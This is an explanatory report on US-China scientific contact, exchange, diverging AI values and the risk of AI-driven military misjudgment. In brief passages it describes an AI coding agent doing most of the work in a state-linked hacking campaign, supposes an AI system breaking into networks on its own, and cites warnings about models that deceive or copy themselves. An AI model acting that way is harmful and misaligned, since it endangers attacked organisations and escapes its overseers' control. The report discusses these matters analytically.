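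Soviet leaders took years to accept limits on missile defenses. When President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in New Jersey in June 1967, Kosygin still insisted that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. At a Pugwash conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defenses and a Soviet military official argued against it. Their disagreement caught the attention of political leaders. In December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash. Moscow agreed in mid-1968 to negotiate limits on defenses, talks began in November 1969, and the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972.

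Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, used Russian archives and interviews to argue that contacts like these were at times crucial to Soviet policy. Rani re-examined his evidence on missile defense and found strong support for the claim that the meetings changed Soviet scientists' minds, but only weak support for the claim that the scientists changed their leaders' minds, because little record survives of what anyone told the leaders. The leaders may also have decided that missile defenses didn't work, in which case they lost almost nothing by giving them up. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the scientists' advice was crucial and that the leaders would have agreed without it. Von Hippel (2025) points out that American bargaining also mattered, since Nixon had to give up most of the American system to get limits on the Soviet one.

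Pugwash worked by giving Soviet physicists an argument about missile defense that they could check themselves, without relying on American claims about secret facts. Trust between the scientists helped the Americans get a hearing. But the meetings did little of what people now expect from contact. The scientists' trust in one another probably did not make their governments more trusting, and there is no evidence that either government used the meetings to explain its plans for missile defense.

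The argument also lasted into the 1980s. After President Reagan proposed a space-based missile defense in 1983, a group of Soviet scientists wrote to their American counterparts. They recalled how American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet colleagues in the 1960s and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds (Physics Today, *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*). Members of the same group advised Moscow not to copy Reagan's program and recommended cheaper countermeasures, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*.

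One success is weak evidence of how well the average dialogue works, especially since Pugwash is famous partly because it succeeded. Its participants also had reasons to overstate its influence. In a 1972 memo quoted in slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention.

That convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program soon after signing it. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long worked against biological weapons, discussed the outbreak with Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986, and Soviet doctors presented their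 case in the United States two years later. He found their explanation plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he led a team to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had been downwind of the laboratory. Years of friendly professional contact had supported a false story, much as a staged report would in the earlier invented example of two states, and Meselson corrected it by investigating in the city itself.

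### The missile gap and the Cuban crisis

Pugwash scientists were already meeting when the United States greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials began to fear a "missile gap". In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 long-range missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about his missile factories, and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, which was still too high.

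Spy satellites did the most to correct the mistaken American belief in a "missile gap" favoring the Soviet Union. The first successful one, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer secretly working for British and American intelligence, also helped. Two of Kennedy's advisers, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, had a chance to discuss the issue in person when they went to Moscow for a Pugwash conference in late 1960. According to Arthur Schlesinger's *A Thousand Days* (1965), a senior Soviet diplomat brought up the missile gap there and warned that Moscow would respond if Kennedy rearmed. The conversation did not settle how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

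Better information did not stop the arms race either. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after its leaders learned it was ahead.

The Cuban missile crisis shows the uses of both surveillance and personal knowledge of a rival. In September 1962 American intelligence analysts, many of them longtime students of the Soviet Union, judged it unlikely that Khrushchev would put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The director of the CIA, John McCone, a businessman with no special knowledge of Russia, suspected that he would. U-2 photographs proved McCone right in October, but they couldn't show what Khrushchev would accept in return for removing the missiles. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev well, told Kennedy that a promise not to invade Cuba might be enough, because Khrushchev could then say he had saved the island. Khrushchev settled the next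 day. Kennedy had also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, so Thompson's advice doesn't fully explain the settlement.

### Study abroad and attitudes

Few students go on to advise a president, so the case for educational exchange depends more on how it changes attitudes. In *How Discrimination Increases Chinese Overseas Students' Support for Authoritarian Rule*, Fan, Pan and colleagues (2020) tested how racism affects Chinese students in America. In the spring of 2020 they surveyed more than 300 Chinese first-year students at 62 American universities and 500 at three top universities in China. The students in America were less nationalistic and less supportive of the Chinese government. They had arrived only recently, so the difference may reflect who goes abroad more than what they learned there. Students in China may also have been more guarded in their answers.

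The researchers then randomly divided the students in America into three groups. All of them read about the death of Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom the authorities had silenced for speaking out about Covid-19, followed by ten real social media comments. One group saw Chinese users criticizing their government, and another saw Americans criticizing it. The third saw American comments, five of which were racist attacks on Chinese people. Two of the researchers report in Good Authority that students who had read the racist comments were more likely than those who had read Chinese criticism to say that China's political system suited China and needed no change. American criticism without racism had no such effect. The racist comments most affected the students who had been least nationalistic.

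The students did not come to think worse of the American political system, so the comments seem to have changed their loyalties but not their beliefs about the United States. The researchers measured this right after the students read the comments, and the effect may fade. But students can have similar experiences repeatedly in daily life. *The Costs of U.S.-China Militarized Rivalry for Chinese and Asian Americans* (Zhao, 2026) describes a rise in hate crimes against Asian Americans over the previous five years and a tendency to treat Chinese American scholars and students as potential spies.

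Studies of people who have lived abroad are somewhat more encouraging. Donglin Han and David Zweig reported in *Images of the World* (2010) that Chinese who had studied in Canada or Japan favored international cooperation more than middle-class Chinese at home did. To reduce the effect of who chooses to go abroad, Calvert Jones compared 571 American students who had either just returned from abroad or were about to leave. In *Exploring the Microfoundations of International Community* (2014), she found that the returnees felt no closer to foreigners and were more nationalistic, but saw other countries as less threatening. National pride evidently need not bring hostility toward other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) likewise found, in American and Chinese survey data, that people who thought their own nation exceptional did not necessarily think worse of the other.

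### Trying to see a rival's point of view

Trying to see the world as a rival sees it can make matters worse, and it isn't enough to produce the understanding that advocates of exchange often hope for. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States, in which they encouraged some people to take the other country's perspective. This made people either more or less inclined to escalate, depending on what they already believed about the other country. That makes sense, because someone who is sure that Beijing wants to dominate the world will probably imagine Chinese leaders planning to do it.

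Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded people of things that theorists expect to ease a security dilemma, such as trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons and the other side's own sense of threat, but perceptions of threat were hard to change.

Part of the difficulty is that people can be bad at guessing why others feel threatened. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) studied 839 Americans. Half explained why they felt threatened by climate change or illegal immigration by rating nine kinds of possible harm. The other half guessed the ratings of people worried about the issue. She counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of real answers, and compared the results with 500 sets of random answers. Guessers who also thought the issue was dangerous did better than chance, but the others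 did not. Considering the worried people's emotions first did not help. Guessing what frightens officials in Beijing is presumably harder, since these were Americans guessing about other Americans, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

Abbe still thinks it is necessary to try to see a rival's point of view. Because the attempt can backfire, she wants security officials to learn more about Chinese culture and ways of thinking, and to look for evidence that could prove their assumptions wrong. The participants in these experiments never met anyone from the other side. A good conversation might supply facts that people can't get by imagining a rival's view, so the results are stronger evidence against exercises in empathy than against meetings.

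### How well the two publics understand each other

The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025) reports that Americans tend to believe China wants to create a new world order and displace the United States. Smeltz and Dong's *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* provides a partial check on that belief. In its 2025 survey of 1,002 adults in China, 48% wanted their country to share world leadership and 41% wanted it to dominate. When Americans last answered a similar question, in 2023, 66% preferred sharing leadership and 22% preferred dominance.

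The American belief is therefore true of a large minority of Chinese people. It is less true of those with a college degree, of whom 57% favored shared leadership and 35% dominance, according to Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues in *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*. But ordinary people's wishes are an uncertain guide to the plans of a government they can't vote out, and some respondents may have been cautious in what they told a stranger on the phone.

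In a Tsinghua University poll cited by China Focus (2025), a program of the Carter Center, 87.6% of Chinese respondents agreed that the United States is trying to hold their country back. It is hard to call this a misperception that more friendships would correct, because 60% of respondents in the American survey wanted to cooperate with China when possible and limit its influence when necessary, and another 18% simply wanted to limit it.

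The two publics disagree more dangerously about military strength. Among Americans, 53% thought the United States was stronger and 11% thought China was, compared with 29% and 31% among Chinese. If Blainey was right that wars begin when countries disagree about their relative power, this gap is more worrying than any dislike between them. Generals have better information than the public, but voters and nationalists can push leaders toward a fight that the generals would rather avoid.

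People also tend to assume that others think as they do. On climate change, the public in both countries and political elites in the United States have underestimated how many people support action. None of these surveys shows whether people with friends or colleagues in the other country judge others' views more accurately.

Feelings toward a rival country can cool even while the two governments are talking. Chinese feeling toward the United States fell from 37 to 34 on a scale from 0 to 100 in the second half of 2025, according to China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), although Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce that October.

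### Misreadings about AI

Officials and their advisers have also made mistakes about AI, and theirs matter more than the public's. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China. Its report gave little evidence that Beijing had such a program, and Chinese policy at the time focused on spreading AI through industry.

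A year later, Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists heard a more accurate account from a Chinese AI expert at a dialogue in Tokyo. The expert said that the big Chinese companies were pursuing AGI but that the idea was not driving Communist Party policy (Kulacki 2025, *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*). This is one unnamed person's view, though it agreed with the published plans, and Kulacki could have learned most of it by reading them. The account also became dated quickly, because three months later China's new five-year plan mentioned paths to general AI.

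Americans have also underestimated what Chinese developers can do. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead of China. By November he had publicly changed his mind after seeing how good new Chinese models were. The release of an open model corrects such errors much as a satellite photograph does, because anyone can download the model and test it, but it doesn't show what the developer is keeping back.

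A common American argument against slowing AI development is that China would ignore the dangers and carry on. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements that contradict the first claim. For example, a Chinese standards body told providers to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and Peking University scientists warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that such fears exist in China but not how common they are. It also doesn't show that China would slow down.

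In China, the corresponding mistake is to see American warnings about safety only as strategy. Chinese officials briefly made this mistake in 2026, when they suspected that the limits on Anthropic's Mythos model were hype or a pretext. Xiao writes that when trust is this low, even well-meant proposals for cooperation can look like competitive moves. History may add to the suspicion. SCCEI's *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity* describes an experiment in which Chinese people who had read an account of their country as a victim of foreign powers were more likely to see foreign actions as attempts to slow China's rise.

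The Chinese suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's proposal to deny China chips and use the extra time for safety is a plan for containment as well as for safety. A Chinese official who saw only the containment would be partly right. More contact with Amodei might convince the official that Amodei's concern about safety is sincere, but the proposal would still deny China chips.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people with close ties to the other country judge its AI industry better. Individual cases are mixed. Kai-Fu Lee had worked in both industries, but he exaggerated China's strength in 2018, when he also ran a fund that invested in Chinese companies. Eric Schmidt, who was Google's chief executive when it hired Lee to run its business in China, underestimated China in 2024. But Helen Toner, one of the reviewers who corrected Lee, was living in Beijing in 2018 to study Chinese AI.

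Work on forecasting gives little reason to expect a large advantage from personal contact. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) scored about 28,000 predictions by 284 experts and found that specialists did barely better in their own field than well-informed people from outside it. But most of those predictions were about events years away. An adviser who must interpret a strange message from Beijing within an hour, as Thompson did with messages from Moscow, may gain more from knowing the people who sent it.

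### Which kinds of contact have evidence behind them

The best evidence is for repeated meetings between specialists who can reach their leaders, although it comes largely from one treaty. Rani concludes that Pugwash needed well-connected Soviet scientists, frequent contact and a moment when leaders were already interested in an agreement. The current AI talks meet the last condition, since Trump and Xi have agreed to set up an incident channel. Some Chinese participants in the track-two dialogues also have access to officials. Frequent contact is harder to arrange when Chinese authorities discourage leading AI researchers from visiting the United States and American visa rules keep changing.

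The evidence that general scholarly conferences reduce misjudgment is weaker. Kennedy (2024), in *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling*, reports that at meetings in Beijing and Washington in 2023, the scholars disagreed as much within each national group as between the two. Learning this could correct an American official who assumes that Chinese views are uniform. The broader claim that exchange reduces misunderstanding comes mostly from people who take part in exchanges, and nobody measured whether the participants understood the other country better afterward. According to Chen, two Fudan University researchers also think scientific ties can stabilize relations, but they want narrower collaboration with clear boundaries.

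If the useful channels are this narrow, the fall in the number of Chinese students in the United States is a poor measure of how much understanding has disappeared. Losing a few dozen people who can speak frankly to one another and to their own leaders could do more harm than the drop in student numbers.

There is little evidence that mass student exchange prevents misjudgment. It may make other countries seem less threatening to students, but bad treatment can undo some of that benefit, and students' opinions may take decades to reach anyone in power. The better argument for exchange is that governments can't train an expert like Llewellyn Thompson, who advised Kennedy on the Soviets during the Cuban missile crisis, in the middle of a crisis. The number of American college students taking Chinese fell by about a quarter between 2013 and 2021, according to the Modern Language Association,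 and very few Americans now study in China. Most of these students will never work in government, but the person who has to explain Beijing's behavior to an American president in 2045 may well have to come from this small group.

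## Whether American and Chinese values on AI are moving apart

American presidents most need advisers who can explain Beijing when the two countries' goals differ. Critics of decoupling fear that Americans and Chinese increasingly want different things, because people who rarely meet stop sharing ideas about what AI is for. "Values" can refer to what governments declare, what the public wants, what researchers consider ethical, or what companies train their models to output.

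The two governments' positions on AI have moved apart since 2025, mainly because the US changed its position. The American and Chinese publics already had very different attitudes to AI, and that gap has stayed about the same. The principles published by researchers in the two countries are still similar. American and Chinese models give very different answers about Chinese politics, but censorship explains this better than decoupling does.

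### Official positions

The two governments published their main statements on AI three days apart. The United States released its plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), on July 23, 2025. China released its own, available in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), at a conference in Shanghai on July 26.

The American and Chinese plans have much in common. Both governments support open-source models, want AI to spread through industry and public services, and want more research into why models behave as they do. The Trump administration proposed a program on controlling AI systems, and Chinese officials want AI to be safe and "controllable". Both positions fit the two countries' earlier agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

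The two governments disagree most about who should make the rules. Chinese officials want them made mainly through the United Nations, with national sovereignty as a guiding principle. The Trump administration complained that international bodies had promoted "cultural agendas that do not align with American values" or had let Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told American diplomats to counter authoritarian influence in those bodies.

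The other big disagreement is over speech. The American plan calls for AI built "with freedom of speech and expression in mind". The Chinese plan promises to protect personal privacy but does not mention free expression or limits on government surveillance. In practice, sovereignty also means each government may decide what its citizens can read.

The two governments have almost swapped positions on discrimination by AI. China's plan calls for eliminating algorithmic bias, as President Biden's 2023 order on AI did. The Trump administration revoked that order and told the agency that writes America's AI risk framework to delete the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion. Americans disagree about what American values are. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse, for example, accuses the administration of gaslighting for making such changes in the name of free speech.

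The timing suggests that decoupling did not cause the split over global AI rules. Both countries endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019 and signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023. They disagreed in February 2025, when China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit and the United States refused. By then, the United States had been restricting chip exports to China by performance for more than two years, but the Trump administration had taken office only three weeks earlier.

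China has since created an institution of its own. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of a proposal Xi had made in 2023 (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). The organization's stated aim, to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", is so general that almost any government could accept it. But if it starts writing technical standards while Washington writes different ones for its allies, the two countries' rules could move further apart.

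In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported the word as "globalist" rather than "robust" (*Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026)).

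That word matters because a president who opposes all robust regulation disagrees with Beijing about whether AI needs firm rules, while one who opposes globalist regulation may disagree only about who should write them. "Globalist" fits his record better, since his Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that June.

Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. According to China's account of the meeting, Trump also called for cooperation, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

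Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave Chinese officials a reason for caution in May, when he said that the United States would put "U.S. values" into AI and "roll those out to the world". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University, interprets this as a bid to set global norms. That interpretation is probably right, but China's new organization is also an attempt to set global norms.

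### What the two publics think of AI

The most useful comparison comes from the polling company Ipsos, which asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. It surveys roughly 1,000 people online in each of the larger countries. In the survey published in early 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans agreed. In 2024 the figures were 83% and 39%. The gap was 43 points before Washington's main chip controls and 44 points after them.

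The Chinese figure had risen nine points by 2025, but the German figure had risen 12 and the French 10, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Enthusiasm in China is probably somewhat lower than these figures, because Ipsos's online sample there is richer, more urban and better educated than the general population.

The same gap also appears among other countries. In 2026, 35% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, 10% thought it was having a positive one, and most thought the effect was mixed. Canadians, Australians and Britons were similarly nervous, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Indonesians and Thais have been nearly as enthusiastic as the Chinese.

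Americans have become more worried about AI. The Pew Research Center asks them whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in a June 2025 survey of about 5,000 adults (Faverio and Kikuchi 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, just after the release of ChatGPT, so Americans seem to have been reacting to the technology rather than to China.

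Neither country is widely trusted abroad to regulate AI. In early 2025, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States. About 60% had little or no trust in China to regulate AI, and 48% said the same of the United States, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

### Privacy and facial recognition

In 2018 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, said that Chinese people were often willing to trade privacy for convenience. Many Chinese internet users were furious, and several surveys suggest that he was wrong about them:

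- In 2018, 76.3% of 8,000 respondents saw certain forms of AI as a threat to their privacy, in a survey by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent (South China Morning Post's *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*).
- In 2019, 80% of 6,152 people surveyed by a newspaper's research center worried that poor security in facial recognition systems would leak their personal information (Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says*).
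- In 2021, 87% of 1,515 people opposed facial recognition in commercial areas, according to a Beijing newspaper's survey in The Star's *Survey* (2021).

These surveys mostly asked about leaks, shops and companies, which limits what they can show. People respond differently to cameras run by the state. *Fear of nothing to hide?* combined a national survey with data on where the Chinese government had installed facial recognition cameras. People did not worry more about privacy where the cameras were present, and most were very willing to accept them.

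Chinese respondents' acceptance of government cameras is hard to interpret because they may be reluctant to criticize the cameras to a stranger. In an Ipsos poll cited in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Eyes on the prize*, 17% of people in China wanted facial recognition used as freely as necessary, which suggests that many want some limit.

Americans also trust the state more than companies with facial recognition. In a 2019 Pew survey, 56% trusted the police to use it responsibly and 36% trusted technology companies. But when the political scientist Genia Kostka and two colleagues surveyed 6,633 internet users in four countries, 67% in China accepted facial recognition, compared with 48% in the United States. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) extended the comparison to contact-tracing apps and social credit systems.

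The two countries differ more in what citizens can do about it. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. No Chinese city could do that over Beijing's objections, but Chinese citizens have won protection against companies. In 2019, a law professor named Guo Bing sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for making him scan his face to enter, and the courts ordered the park to delete his data.

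National rules followed in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which require apps and websites to offer a way to log in without facial recognition and to keep facial data on the device that collected it. The rules exempt research and the training of AI models, which is a large exemption in a country that wants to lead in AI.

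### Ethics among researchers

In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with Peking University, Tsinghua University and others, published AI principles that many American scientists could have endorsed. The principles call for respecting human privacy, dignity, freedom and autonomy.

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Ó hÉigeartaigh and four colleagues, two of them based in Beijing, argued that misunderstanding damages trust between East Asia and the West more than people usually suppose, and that fundamental disagreement damages it less. One of their examples is China's social credit system. The system was a mix of blacklists and local experiments, but Western accounts often describe it as a single score that rates every citizen's behavior.

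They also argued that people can agree on a practical rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, an American and a Chinese engineer might both want a drone to return home when it loses contact with its operator. The American may be thinking of the laws of war and the Chinese engineer of the army's chain of command, but the same software would satisfy both.

The argument is persuasive, but it rests on examples, and the researchers did not measure how much of the distrust comes from misunderstanding. Clearing up a misunderstanding can also leave a real dispute. An American who learns that there is no universal social credit score may still object to a government blacklist that stops people from buying train tickets.

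Officials have made similar mistakes about each other. R. David Edelman writes in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* that around 2020, defense officials in Washington and Beijing each suspected the other side of putting AI in or near control of nuclear launches. Neither government later defended taking such a risk.

Misunderstanding can also make people seem to agree when they don't. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials also use it for political stability. Under the Chinese standard that includes a warning about deceptive models, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, companies are also supposed to suspend a user who enters "illegal, unhealthy" information three times in a row, or five times in a day. An American and a Chinese researcher who sign a statement on AI safety may both sincerely worry about losing control of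 AI, but the Chinese researcher's employer also has to treat a question about Tiananmen Square as a safety problem.

It is hard to tell whether researchers' values are moving apart. Organizations publish principles partly to look responsible, and joint statements come from people who already agree. Nobody seems to have asked representative groups of AI researchers in both countries the same ethical questions every few years.

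### What the models say about politics

The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked American and Chinese models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of the questions, while GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often wrong. The difference between Chinese and American models was larger than the difference between asking in Chinese and in English. If censored Chinese text in the training data were the main cause, the language of the question should have mattered more, so the companies' own choices are probably a bigger cause.

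In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The center is part of a government that wants people to avoid Chinese models, but its result is consistent with the academic one.

American models have political leanings too. Researchers at Ghent University and elsewhere asked a range of models to describe about 4,000 political figures, in English and in Chinese, and then to rate how positive each description was. Western models described figures associated with liberal democratic values more positively, though results also differed between models from different American companies. These tests measure a wider set of attitudes than the questions about Chinese politics, and the differences were less stark.

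Both governments have rules about this, but China's go much further. Since 2023, public AI services in China have had to uphold "core socialist values". The technical standard that Wasil and Durgin quote requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted questions cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't comply by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

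The American rule applies only to what the government buys. An order Trump signed in July 2025 requires federal agencies to choose language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Computer Weekly quotes the order as requiring "neutral and nonpartisan tools".

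Neutrality is hard to define. Caleb Withers, in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), points out that a model may lean one way because its most useful training text did, even if no developer intended it. He thinks officials will need ways to distinguish this from deliberate steering. Some steering is easy to spot. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians.

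Decoupling did not create the difference between American and Chinese models. China was blocking foreign websites long before the chip controls, and Google closed its censored Chinese search engine in 2010. OpenAI doesn't serve China, but an American chatbot offered there would have to follow the same rules as a Chinese one, so most users in China would still get censored answers.

Differences in values between Chinese and American models are easier to undo abroad when the models are open, because developers there can retrain them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Michael Depp of CNAS wants the US government to support more of this work. Distillation may also make Chinese models more like American ones, since a model trained on Claude's answers could pick up some of Claude's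 attitudes along with its skills. If so, stopping distillation would make the models less alike.

### The "clash of civilizations"

The political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted in 1993 that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilizations. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, then head of policy planning at the State Department, applied the idea to China, calling the rivalry a fight with "a really different civilization". The idea returned after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when American commentators warned that China would set the world's cultural norms.

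Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, calls this narrative manufactured and thinks profit is driving it. Her first example is Shyam Sankar, a senior executive at Palantir, who told Wall Street analysts that the United States was "at war with China". Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, and a conflict with China would increase demand for it.

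Povolny compares DeepSeek, which stays silent about Tiananmen Square, with Google's Gemini, which readily listed Xi's human rights abuses but declined to do the same for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Gemini later stopped answering questions about any political figure. The comparison shows that American companies also restrict political answers for reasons they don't fully explain. But Google chose its policy, and an American who dislikes it can use another chatbot, whereas every public chatbot in China has to follow the state's rules.

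People who think the conflict in values is real can point out that it predates decoupling. In 2013 a Communist Party directive known as Document Number Nine warned officials against constitutional democracy, a free press and the idea of universal values. Student exchanges and joint research were growing quickly at the time, so isolation can't have caused the conflict. A Chinese writer who lost an account that year for mentioning Tiananmen would be unlikely to believe that American defense contractors had invented it.

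The conflict over speech is real, but it is with China's political system, which many Chinese people also object to, rather than with Chinese civilization. Taiwan shares much of China's language and cultural heritage, and it has a free press and competitive elections.

Research on moral attitudes doesn't fit well with the idea of a civilizational divide either. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. People in China were less inclined than Americans to favor the young over the old, but so were people in Japan and Taiwan, which are on America's side in the technology contest. Almost everywhere, people preferred to save more lives rather than fewer.

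The Chinese government talks about civilizations too. In his Global Civilization Initiative of 2023, Xi asked countries not to impose their values on others. His version sounds more peaceful than Skinner's, but under it criticism of Chinese censorship also counts as an attack on Chinese culture.

### Evidence that could settle the question

If decoupling drives values apart, attitudes should diverge faster between countries that cut ties than between those that kept them. The Ipsos figures allow a rough test. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in optimism between China and the United States grew from 43 points to 44, while the gap between China and Canada shrank from 46 to 43. Critics of decoupling would expect a difference in this direction. But the Chinese figures are the same in both comparisons, so the four-point difference comes entirely from optimism rising eight points in Canada and four in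 the United States. With samples of about 1,000, a difference of less than about six points could easily be chance.

Canada is also an imperfect comparison because it has had its own disputes with Beijing. Singapore would be better because it has kept close ties with both powers. A survey of researchers could go further by comparing those who have lost partners in the other country with similar researchers who have not, as the studies of American scientists' citations and funding did.

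To test whether rhetoric is creating the conflict, pollsters could ask people before and after a burst of hostile speeches how much they fear the other country's AI and whether shops should be allowed to scan their faces. If fear rises but the answers about face scanning stay the same, the speeches have changed people's view of the rival but not their values.

Models could provide the clearest record of whether values are moving apart, because testers can put the same questions to every new release. Chinese models will probably keep avoiding Tiananmen Square whatever happens to trade. Stronger evidence of divergence would be if American and Chinese models began to give different answers on uncensored subjects, such as how much to tell an elderly patient about a fatal diagnosis.

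## How misjudgment about AI could lead to a military crisis

A false belief in the United States or China about what the other country has done with AI, or is about to do, is more dangerous than a disagreement about what AI should tell a dying patient. Officials might mistake a criminal's hack for an attack by the rival state, or blame the rival's government for a break-in that a company's AI system carried out on its own. They might fear that the rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead. They might also act on bad advice from an AI system because they have no time to check it.

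No publicly known AI incident has caused a military crisis between the United States and China. Decoupling mainly increases the fear that one country will gain an unbeatable lead in AI. It affects the other dangers less, and some kinds of separation reduce them.

### Mistaking a cyber incident for a state attack

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into computers at a series of American military bases. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had been coaching them. Because fighting had not begun, American officials had time to discard the false belief that a government had ordered the attack.

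AI makes it easier to mistake a criminal cyberattack for a state one. A sophisticated attack used to be a sign of a large, well-trained organization. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, and that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work. A few criminals with a similar tool might now be able to carry out an attack that once took a government team.

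American officials also have some reason to assume the worst. Since 2023 they have accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American power, water and transport networks to disrupt them in a war. If Honolulu lost power during a dispute over Taiwan, Washington would probably suspect those hackers first, even if a criminal gang had caused the outage. A meeting with Chinese officials in Geneva in December 2024 gave Washington better information but did not reassure it. According to the Wall Street Journal, the Chinese officials made remarks that the Americans present took as an indirect admission and as a warning about supporting Taiwan.

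Retaliation might begin without a human decision. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that governments have a motive to build a "cyber dead hand", a system that would strike back automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. Such a system might respond to a severed cable as if it were an invasion. There is no public evidence that any country has built one.

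Experiments with people are more reassuring. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran a crisis game with 580 players, in which some teams learned that hackers might be able to get into their nuclear command systems. The researchers reported in 2023 that fear of such hacking gave teams no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. They were more worried about overconfidence, because teams that trusted their ability to hack the enemy attacked its forces more aggressively. Governments have also hacked one another for decades without going to war over it.

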